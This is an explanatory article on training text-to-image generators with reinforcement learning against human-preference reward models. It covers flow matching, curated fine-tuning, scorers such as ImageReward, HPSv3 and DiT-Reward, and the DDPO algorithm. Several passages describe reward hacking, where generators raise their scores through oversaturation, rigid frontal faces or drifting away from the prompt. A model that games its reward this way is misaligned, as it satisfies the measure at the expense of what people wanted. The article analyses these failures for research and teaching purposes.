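# Training image generators with reinforcement learning from human-preference reward models

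## How image generators are trained, and where a reward model comes in

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns from a huge collection of captioned images, often scraped from the web. It can then draw almost anything, but the quality is very uneven. In post-training, developers try to reduce defects, match the prompt more closely, and make the pictures more visually appealing. One family of post-training methods uses reinforcement learning. The generator makes pictures, a second network called a reward model scores each one based on what it has learned from human judgments, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

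### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it in small steps, usually working on a compressed version of the image that a separate decoder expands at the end.

Flow matching has the simpler arithmetic. Take a training image $x_0$ and a noise image $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blend them:

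$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The direction from picture to noise is $\epsilon - x_0$, known as the velocity. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and has to guess the velocity. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the standard supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

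$\theta$ is the network's weights, $v_\theta$ is its prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, noise draws and values of $t$. Training adjusts the weights until the squared error stops shrinking.

The error never reaches zero because many different images could have produced the same noisy blend. The best available guess is their average. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the velocity as pointing towards this average of the noise-free images consistent with the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, the average is blurry. As the noise decreases, fewer images are consistent with the noisy one, so the average becomes sharper.

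To make a new picture, the sampler starts with random noise. The network predicts the velocity, and the sampler uses it to move the image a small step toward a clean picture, then repeats the process. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many of these experiments, takes 40 steps by default.

A diffusion model learns in nearly the same way, though its network usually predicts the noise in the blend. The practical difference is that the standard diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a flow-matching sampler normally adds none, so the starting noise alone determines the picture.

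Generators of both kinds commonly use classifier-free guidance (CFG). Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a model to predict both with and without a condition, which for these generators is the prompt. At each step the sampler combines the two predictions as $w \cdot (\text{with prompt}) + (1-w) \cdot (\text{without prompt})$. Setting $w$ above 1 pushes the result past the prompted prediction and away from the unprompted one. This strengthens the prompt's influence and improves quality, but makes the images less varied.

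### What the supervised loss leaves out

The loss has no term for quality. It treats every training image as a correct answer, so a badly lit snapshot counts as much as a prize-winning photograph. A network that minimized the loss perfectly would produce dull pictures as often as they appear in its training data. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that training a diffusion model more strictly for likelihood (the probability it assigns to real data) often makes its images look worse.

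One remedy, curated fine-tuning, keeps the same loss but continues supervised training on a small set of images chosen for their quality. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) argues for this approach, using a Meta generator of the same name that was pretrained on 1.1 billion images. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000, general annotators cut that to 20,000, and annotators with a grounding in photography picked the final 2,000 for fine-tuning. On one standard set of prompts, raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one for visual appeal 82.9% of the time. Fine-tuning had to stop within 15,000 iterations, while the loss was still falling, because a longer run would have overfitted to so small a set.

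Dai and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model could already make beautiful pictures, but not reliably. If so, fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mostly restricts the output to the better pictures the model could already make.

The method works and is still used. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage on images that people or strong models have selected. But selecting the images is laborious, and the results are not always good. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on highly artistic images "inevitably degrades" the match between image and prompt, and its developers had to rebalance the data to compensate. Dai and colleagues had seen no such loss, so it probably depends on which images are selected.

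It is also unclear what to look for in an image for fine-tuning. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) argue that people find the useful properties hard to describe, or even to spot consistently. They reduced some 10 billion web images to 3,350, using a pretrained diffusion model's internal activations to rank the candidates, though the ranking still depended on 1,000 images that the team had scored by hand. Five versions of Stable Diffusion that they tuned on this set beat the untuned originals on aesthetics in 57% to 69% of human comparisons, but the largest of the five did worse than its original on visible defects.

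### Judging instead of showing

Someone who wants a machine to have good taste could try to write taste down as a formula. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for fine-tuning, concedes that aesthetic quality "is difficult to formalize" and that automatic scorers can misread professional photographs, whose lighting and composition a single number does not always capture. (Its makers then used such a scorer as a filter anyway, for want of anything better at that scale.)

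Supplying examples avoids the need for a formula, but someone has to make or find them. Judging a finished picture is much easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but can't demonstrate it. Its showpiece was a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. It would have been hard to steer the robot through a backflip or write a reward for one, but people could watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. The researchers found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could give them numerical scores.

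Curation also relies on human judgment. The *Emu* annotators had written rules about composition, lighting and color, but then had to answer questions without a rule to go by, such as whether an image was among the best photos they had ever seen of its subject. When a curator rejects an image, it is removed from the set, so the generator learns nothing from the rejection. A reward model can learn from rejections as well as approvals, and can then score the generator's own mistakes.

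Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can give, so a model has to predict what they would say. Christiano and colleagues asked humans about less than 1% of what their agents did and used a learned predictor to score the rest.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. **Prompt.** The program draws a prompt from a list.
2. **Sample.** The generator, in its current state, makes one or more images for it from fresh noise.
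3. **Score.** The reward model assigns each finished image a number, $r(x_0, c)$.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm changes the generator's weights so that images like the high scorers become more probable and images like the low scorers less so. Policy-gradient methods do this by treating each denoising step as a decision that the final score rewards.

The generator changes between rounds, so its images do too. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with supervised training on a fixed batch of the original model's images, even one that gives the better images more weight. With a fixed batch, the generator can only imitate good examples that the original model happened to produce. In the reinforcement learning loop, the reward model also scores images made after training began. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026)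 makes a related point about the alternative that takes the least compute, generating many images and keeping the best. This works only if the model already makes good images often enough.

The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\, r(x_0, c) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big) \big]$$

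The symbol $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)$ is the generator's probability distribution over images for prompt $c$, so the first term is the average score over prompts and the images the generator makes for them. In the second term, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator has moved from it. The divergence is the average, over images the new generator makes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each image's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence.

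Fan and colleagues added the penalty because a generator trained only to maximize the reward may overfit to it and lose abilities the original model had. The divergence between finished images can't be computed directly, because countless denoising paths can lead to the same image. Fan and colleagues instead penalize the divergence at every denoising step, and prove that the sum over steps is at least as large as the divergence between finished images. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) uses the same step-by-step form for flow-matching models.

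The objective's ideal solution multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{\,r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If one picture scores a point higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is large, reinforcement learning therefore resembles what Dai and colleagues think curated fine-tuning does, shifting probability among pictures the model could already make. When $\beta$ is small, the score outweighs the original probabilities, and the generator may end up making pictures that the original would almost never have produced.

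Training a generator against a reward model has two characteristic failures, reward hacking and diversity collapse. In reward hacking, the generator raises its score without getting closer to what people wanted, or while getting further from it. This can happen because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimization exploits its errors. In diversity collapse, the generator's output narrows until different random seeds give nearly the same image or style. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts lost diversity as a form of reward hacking, but the two are worth distinguishing because a collapsed generator may still produce images that are each good.

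The KL penalty limits both, but it limits collapse less than one might expect. Suppose a generator now produces only images that used to make up one thousandth of its output, and their relative frequencies stay the same. The divergence is then $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.69, so an average gain of 0.7 points in the score would outweigh it.

### What "data-free" covers

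Black and colleagues describe adapting a pretrained generator with only a reward function and "without any further data curation". People sometimes call such training data-free, which is accurate only in that this stage uses no target images. It still needs prompts, though these can be few. For their experiment on aesthetic quality, Black and colleagues used the names of 45 common animals. The training also depends on the images used to pretrain the generator and, usually, on human ratings used to train the reward function.

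The scorer in that experiment was the LAION aesthetics predictor. The founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built the predictor to filter those datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) explains the design. An image first goes through CLIP, an OpenAI network that converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The predictor multiplies each number in the image's list by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

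Black and colleagues say the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings. *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* (Biderman) describes the source of these ratings, a collection of AI-generated pictures that users scored from 1 to 10. According to Schuhmann, the second and better-known version of the predictor was also trained on logos and about 250,000 photographs from a competition website, so 176,000 is an undercount for that version. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the predictor and found that the competition photographs received about 210 votes each on average. The few hundred weights in the second version were therefore trained on data from more than 50 million votes.

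Human taste also had an influence at other points. Schuhmann tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to the people building it. LAION then used the predictor to select training images for the first Stable Diffusion, and Black and colleagues started from a version of that model. Their generator had therefore already been trained on images the predictor rated highly before they used the predictor as a reward.

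The generator will move toward the raters' taste, so it matters who the raters were. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings mostly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the collection of AI-generated pictures. When the team scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. In a second art collection, 208 of 214 street scenes and other works by Edouard Cortès reached that threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

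The predictor also never sees the prompt. It scores the image alone, and a handsome picture of the wrong animal loses no points.

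## ImageReward: learning a score from human rankings

A scorer that takes the prompt as input can give a lower score to an image that shows the wrong animal. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a scorer by training a network on people's rankings of several images made from the same prompt. Later scorers are more accurate, but most are built in much the same way, and the paper explains in unusual detail how to turn a group's preferences into a single score.

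### Collecting the rankings

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion, together with the resulting images. An algorithm picked 10,000 prompts covering a wide range of subjects, each with 4 to 9 images.

A professional annotation company supplied the annotators. Candidates studied a guide and took a test, and the researchers rejected those whose answers differed too much from the researchers' and other annotators' answers. Each annotator first sorted the prompt into a category and flagged it if it was unclear or harmful. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies. Finally, they dragged the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in a slot. Inspectors checked the work and reassigned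 invalid annotations to other annotators.

The researchers wrote rules into the annotation guide for whatever they could put into words, for example, that Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn has one horn. When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually outweighed the match to the prompt. The highest fidelity rating was for images that were "beautiful and coordinated", but annotators had to decide which images qualified. For borderline cases, the researchers asked them to consider which image they would rather receive from an AI painter.

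After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because $k$ images contain $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four images and 36 for nine. Excluding ties, the rankings gave 136,892 pairs, about 15 per prompt. Only one person ranked the images for each prompt, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness.

### Turning a ranking into a score

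ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. A small added network turns BLIP's combined representation of the image and prompt into one number, the score. Training uses only the rankings, not the 1-to-7 ratings, so the network has no target score for each image and instead learns to produce scores that match people's rankings.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two images for the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

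$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers the first image. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

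The loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37, if the annotator chose the first image, and $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17, if the annotator chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than twice as much as an expected one.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Each training pair also contains only images from the same prompt.

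When people disagree about a pair and a share $q$ of them prefer the first image, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 0.62 for a 65–35 split and 2.2 for a 90–10 split. A reward model trained this way therefore encodes how one-sided a preference is across people, not how strongly any one person feels.

The network overfitted quickly during training, and freezing 70% of BLIP's layers gave the best results. Increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

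### How accurate can a scorer be?

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts that they had kept out of training. It gave the higher score to the image that the annotator preferred 65.1% of the time, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figure was 57.4% for the LAION aesthetics predictor and 54.8% for CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

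People often disagree about which image in a pair is better. On a separate set of 40 prompts, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. Although its accuracy looks low, ImageReward therefore predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have.

A scorer can match individual annotators more often than the 65% rate at which they agree with each other, because it learns from many people. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular image of a pair. Two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a scorer that always picks the more popular image matches a given person with probability $p$, which is at least as high. If $p$ were the same for every pair, agreement of 65.3% would imply that $p$ is about 78%. In reality, some pairs divide people more than others, which lowers the limit. By this reasoning, a perfect scorer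 would match individual annotators between 65% and 78% of the time.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, could measure this directly because ten people ranked every group of images in their test set. Two people agreed 78.1% of the time, but one person agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. Their scorer, HPSv2, reached 83.3%. (The ImageReward data show the opposite pattern. One annotator matched the majority on only 53.9% of pairs, which is odd, since a majority should be easier to agree with than a single colleague.)

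Random errors in such a score are less of a problem for a generator trained on it than systematic errors. Reinforcement learning averages over many images, so random errors largely cancel out. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared six generators. ImageReward's average scores ranked them in the same order as human judges did, although it gets about a third of individual pairs wrong. Errors that always favor the same kind of picture don't cancel, and training amplifies them.

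The score is also least reliable on close comparisons, which matter most for training a good generator. In the HPSv2 test set, annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs that compared the early generator GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.2% of pairs that compared two versions of Stable Diffusion. During reinforcement learning, all the compared images come from one generator, so once it has stopped making obvious mistakes, most comparisons are close.

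Finally, optimization can turn a mild preference into a near-total one. With $\beta = 1$ in the KL-penalized objective, a score gap of 0.62 multiplies the higher-scoring image's relative probability by 1.9, the ratio of 65 votes to 35. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 490. The generator then makes the higher-scoring kind of image almost every time, even though about a third of people prefer the other.

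### Bigger datasets

ImageReward's 137,000 pairs were soon a small dataset. Other groups found cheaper sources of judgments, or paid for many more of them.

In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected preference data from the chat logs of a Discord server where people made pictures with Stable Diffusion. Users who liked one image in a batch sent it back to the bot for refinement. The logs contained 25,205 such choices by 2,659 users, among 98,807 images. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on these choices became the first Human Preference Score (HPS). It picked the user's favorite from each batch 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a human judge and 26.1% for random guessing.

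Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app to collect people's preferences between generated images. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and chose one or declared a tie. After each choice, the app replaced the losing image with a new one. This produced 583,747 training choices from 4,375 people, and fine-tuning CLIP on them took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The resulting scorer, PickScore, reached 70.5% agreement with users, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The measure gives half credit for some ties, so guessing scores 56.8%.

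Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, which is true in a narrow sense, because the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues and didn't know what the user wanted to see. The LAION predictor did no better than guessing.

The app also recorded which user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit separate rewards for 631 of the most active users, treating disagreement between users as a difference in taste rather than noise.

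For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues went back to paid annotation. They employed 57 contractors at 20 to 25 yuan an hour and collected 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images. They worried that the earlier datasets were biased, since these contained mainly images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. The prompts were also skewed, with about 15% of those in DiffusionDB naming one artist, Greg Rutkowski. The team used nine generators plus real photographs, and had ChatGPT remove the style words from the prompts.

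Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, expanded this dataset to 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images. They added newer generators, choices made by Midjourney users, and 57,759 high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and the team trained only on those pairs where its measure of agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels much cleaner but discards the close calls. The photographs were meant to show the scorer what the best images look like. The team selected them by keeping the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetics predictor, so an automatic scorer had shaped the data before the annotators saw it.

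### Bigger networks

HPSv3 also replaced CLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that processes images and text together and can answer questions about them. This mattered more than the other design changes. On the new test set, a CLIP scorer reached 63.5%, a VLM with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%, and one with 7 billion reached 76.9%. A new loss function, which lets the network output an uncertainty for each score, added only 0.6 points.

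Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, assembled 236,000 examples for their scorer, UnifiedReward, from existing datasets and collected no new human judgments. Fewer than 70,000 of the examples concern generated images. The rest cover video and questions about the content of images. On the public benchmark GenAI-Bench, excluding ties, UnifiedReward chose the preferred image 70.9% of the time, compared with 68.4% for HPSv2, 67.2% for PickScore and 65.0% for ImageReward.

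Training on the image-generation data alone gave 64.0% accuracy, and training for longer on the same data gave 65.0%, so the other tasks evidently helped. Using a newer 32-billion-parameter VLM as the base raised accuracy to 79.0%. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a successor that can also reason step by step before giving a verdict.

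In *RewardDance*, a ByteDance project, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed how a VLM produces its score. Their model takes two images, the prompt and a list of criteria, and answers whether the second image is better. The reward is the probability it assigns to the word "yes". They trained versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters on preference pairs with written explanations from a stronger model. Accuracy on pairs from outside datasets rose from 69.1% for the smallest version to 80.9% for the largest.

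They then trained generators with each version to see whether a more accurate scorer leads to better images. For ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, human ratings of how well images matched their prompts rose from 74.1 without a reward model to 74.9 with the smallest and 84.8 with the largest. A scorer's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own dataset predicted these results poorly. The 4-billion version was less accurate on those pairs than the 2-billion version (65.4% against 69.4%), yet it produced the better Seedream, at 79.5 against 75.3. Accuracy on the outside pairs predicted the results better. These results don't show a gain in beauty, which the team lists as future work.

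The newest design uses an image generator as the scorer. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) feeds Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large a finished image with a little noise added, and trains a small network to turn the generator's internal activations into a score. It uses the same mix of training data as HPSv3. Even with the generator frozen, the scorer reached 72.3% on the HPSv3 test set, well above every scorer from 2023. This fits what Dai and colleagues suspected, that a pretrained generator already has much of what it needs to make good pictures. Training the whole network raised the figure to 77.6%.

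Yang and colleagues also compared most of these scorers on four test sets. The table shows how often, in percent, each scorer picked the image that people preferred.

| Scorer | Human judgments behind it | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor (2022) | ratings of single images | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
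| HPS (2023) | 25,205 choices | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 choices | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs, plus older datasets | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward (2026) | same mixture as HPSv3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on the Pick-a-Pic test. The 65.1% in the table comes from Yang and colleagues, who reran the released model under that test's official rules.

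The 2023 scorers now trail badly on images from recent generators, as the last column shows. But on ImageReward's own test set, scores have risen only two points despite three years of work and roughly ten times as much data. This is probably because a single annotator ranked the images for each ImageReward prompt, and no scorer can predict one person's idiosyncrasies. The HPSv2 and HPSv3 tests use judgments from many people per pair, which makes their labels more predictable. PickScore still leads at predicting the choices of the users it learned from.

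A better score on these tests doesn't make a scorer safe to optimize against. When Yang and colleagues trained the same generator with HPSv3 and with DiT-Reward, visible reward hacking began at a similar stage in both runs, and faces and objects became frontal and rigid. HPSv3 also led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colors, stray faces and a weaker match to the prompt. Both scorers had learned from the same human choices, so their base networks must have caused at least some of these biases.

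### What a scorer costs

Building a scorer takes a great deal of human work, as curating images does. Annotators rated and ranked roughly 50,000 images to produce ImageReward's pairs. But developers can reuse a scorer on other generators without collecting new ratings. Wang and colleagues applied UnifiedReward to three generators, and Wu and colleagues used RewardDance on both Seedream and FLUX.1-dev, an open model from another company. Each additional generator still requires computing, but some scorers run quickly. HPSv3 takes 89 milliseconds per image and DiT-Reward takes 54, while UnifiedReward takes about a second.

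Xu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the generator on its own images, selected by ImageReward. Each round required 100,000 new images and kept the best 10,000. After one round, people preferred the tuned generator to the original about half the time, and after three rounds only 21% of the time. Their ReFL method, which trains the generator directly on the score, won 59% of its comparisons.

A curated set can serve more than one generator too, as Startsev and colleagues' set did. Scorers also go out of date. PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% on the HPSv2 test to 65.6% on the HPSv3 test, which includes images from newer generators. So far, researchers have responded by collecting a larger set of annotations each time.

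Preference data may not have to be so expensive. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, describe large-scale pairwise annotation as expensive, but they point to evidence that training on a well-chosen 5% of an existing preference dataset can work better than training on all of it. If that holds up, much of the money spent on annotation has gone into comparisons that added little.

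## DDPO: treating denoising as a series of rewarded decisions

Training has to make high-scoring images more probable, but nobody can calculate how probable a particular image is under a diffusion model. Black and colleagues' 2023 method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), instead uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps, which are easy to calculate.

### The probability nobody can compute

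Let $x_T$ be the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished image, with $T$ denoising steps between them. (Here $t$ is the number of steps still to go, not a fraction between 0 and 1.) Because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a great many paths can end at the same picture. The picture's probability is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

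The integral covers every possible value of every intermediate image. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator in these experiments, works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers each, so with 50 steps the integral has about 819,000 variables.

Reward-weighted regression is one way to train without this probability. The generator makes images and is then trained on them with the ordinary denoising loss, except that images with higher scores get more weight. The weight can grow exponentially with the score, or it can be one above some threshold and zero below it, which amounts to fine-tuning the generator on only its highest-scoring images.

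Black and colleagues object that this method relies on two approximations. The weighting only roughly maximizes the reward, and the denoising loss is only a bound on the image's true likelihood. They found that together these approximations hurt the results significantly.

### Each step as a decision

DDPO keeps a record of the whole path from noise to image. At each step, the network's prediction determines an average next image $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of the step it actually took is therefore a short formula:

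$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

DDPO treats image generation as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each depends only on the current state. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the scorer's rating of the finished image, $r(x_0, c)$.

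Training should raise the average reward, so it needs the gradient of that average with respect to the network's weights. The difficulty is that the weights affect the reward only by changing which images come out. A standard identity, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, deals with this:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \int r\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta = \int r\, p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta \,\big]$$

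The right-hand side is an average over samples, which the generator can supply. Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of the whole path. That is a product of step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

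For a single denoising step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mu_\theta$ is $(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$, and the numerator is the random noise that the sampler added. If the finished image receives a positive reward, training moves the network's prediction in the direction of that noise, so that next time it tends to go that way without the noise. A negative reward moves the prediction the other way.

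All 50 denoising steps receive the same credit, although some of them probably made the image worse. Separating the helpful steps from the rest requires averaging over many images, which is why policy gradients are so noisy.

The formula uses the reward only as a number. Unlike methods that follow the scorer's gradient, it doesn't depend on how the scorer computed that number, so any program that can grade an image can supply the reward.

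### Baselines, reuse and clipping

Aesthetic scores are nearly always positive, typically between 5 and 6. Training on them directly would make every sampled image more likely and favor the better ones only slightly. DDPO therefore subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantage $\hat{A}$. Subtracting an average doesn't bias the gradient, because $\nabla \log p$ averages to zero over the generator's own samples.

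Black and colleagues kept a separate running average of rewards for each prompt. Suppose peacock pictures average 6.2 and ant pictures 5.2. An ant picture that scores 5.5 is better than most ant pictures, but it would count as a failure against a shared average of 5.7, while a poor peacock picture could still count as a success.

Sampling is expensive, since each image takes 50 denoising steps, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, though, the generator is no longer the one that made the images. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each step with the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

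$$w_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the earlier steps, since these determine how likely the generator is to reach $x_t$ at all. Using one step's ratio alone is a good approximation only while the generator has barely changed. DDPO keeps the changes small with a device from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models. In the form that Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, adopted, the objective is

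$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t} \min\big( w_t \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A} \big) \Big]$$

The objective stops rising once $w_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ for an image whose reward was above its average, or drops below $1-\epsilon$ for an image whose reward was below it. Past these limits the gradient is zero, so the batch no longer moves the model in that direction.

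Zhang and colleagues set the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to just 0.0001. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), who developed a rival method called PRDP, found in their tests that DDPO was stable with clipping but unstable without it, even on 45 prompts.

A range that narrow leaves little room for rounding errors. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a 2026 troubleshooting guide for a training library, describes runs in which the average ratio was 0.99996 before any update. The library had computed the probabilities in full precision and then stored the intermediate images in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, this error alone would use up 40% of the allowed deviation below 1.

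### File size as a reward

Black and colleagues first tested DDPO with a reward based on file size rather than human preference. In one run they rewarded Stable Diffusion for images that make small JPEG files, and in a separate run for images that make large ones. All the images had the same dimensions, so file size depended only on their content. Users can't request a file size in the prompt, because web captions almost never mention it. The prompts in this test were animal names.

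The generator learned to make small files by removing backgrounds and smoothing the animals, and large files by adding fine-grained noise. DDPO did better than both versions of reward-weighted regression on these two file-size rewards and on aesthetic quality.

File size is also the reward that best fits the description "data-free", because its scorer is a compression program and needs no human ratings. Black described a way to train diffusion models "without necessarily requiring any training data". The Decoder repeated the claim in *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data*, whose headline omits "necessarily".

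### Artistic drawings: success or drift?

Training on the LAION aesthetics predictor's scores, with the 45 animal names as prompts, shifted the model's output from naturalistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings. In the first round of experiments, these tended to be minimalist, black-and-white line drawings, which Black and colleagues took as a sign of what kind of image the predictor scores higher.

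They then found that the scores were wrong. They had run the predictor on Google's TPU chips, where a low-precision number format distorted the output of the CLIP image encoder and therefore the predictor's scores. Black expected the line drawings to disappear once the team reran the experiments.

The training raised the generator's scores, as intended. A preference for art is also consistent with Taylor and colleagues' audit of the predictor. But the prompts named an animal and no medium, and the original model would have better served someone who wanted a photograph of a rabbit.

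The faulty scorer makes the result harder to defend as a success. The line drawings seemed to reflect a coherent, if austere, taste, and the researchers read them that way until somebody checked the arithmetic. An observer evidently can't tell from the pictures alone whether a generator has learned the raters' preferences or an error in the software.

Deng and colleagues ran DDPO for longer on the same predictor and the same 45 animals, with 250 rounds of sampling and updating. The generator ended up ignoring the prompts and making similar images for every animal. A change of style is a matter of taste if the rabbit is still recognizable, but a generator that no longer draws the rabbit has clearly drifted. The reward could not measure this drift because it doesn't take the prompt as input, but scores from HPSv2 and PickScore, which do, got worse.

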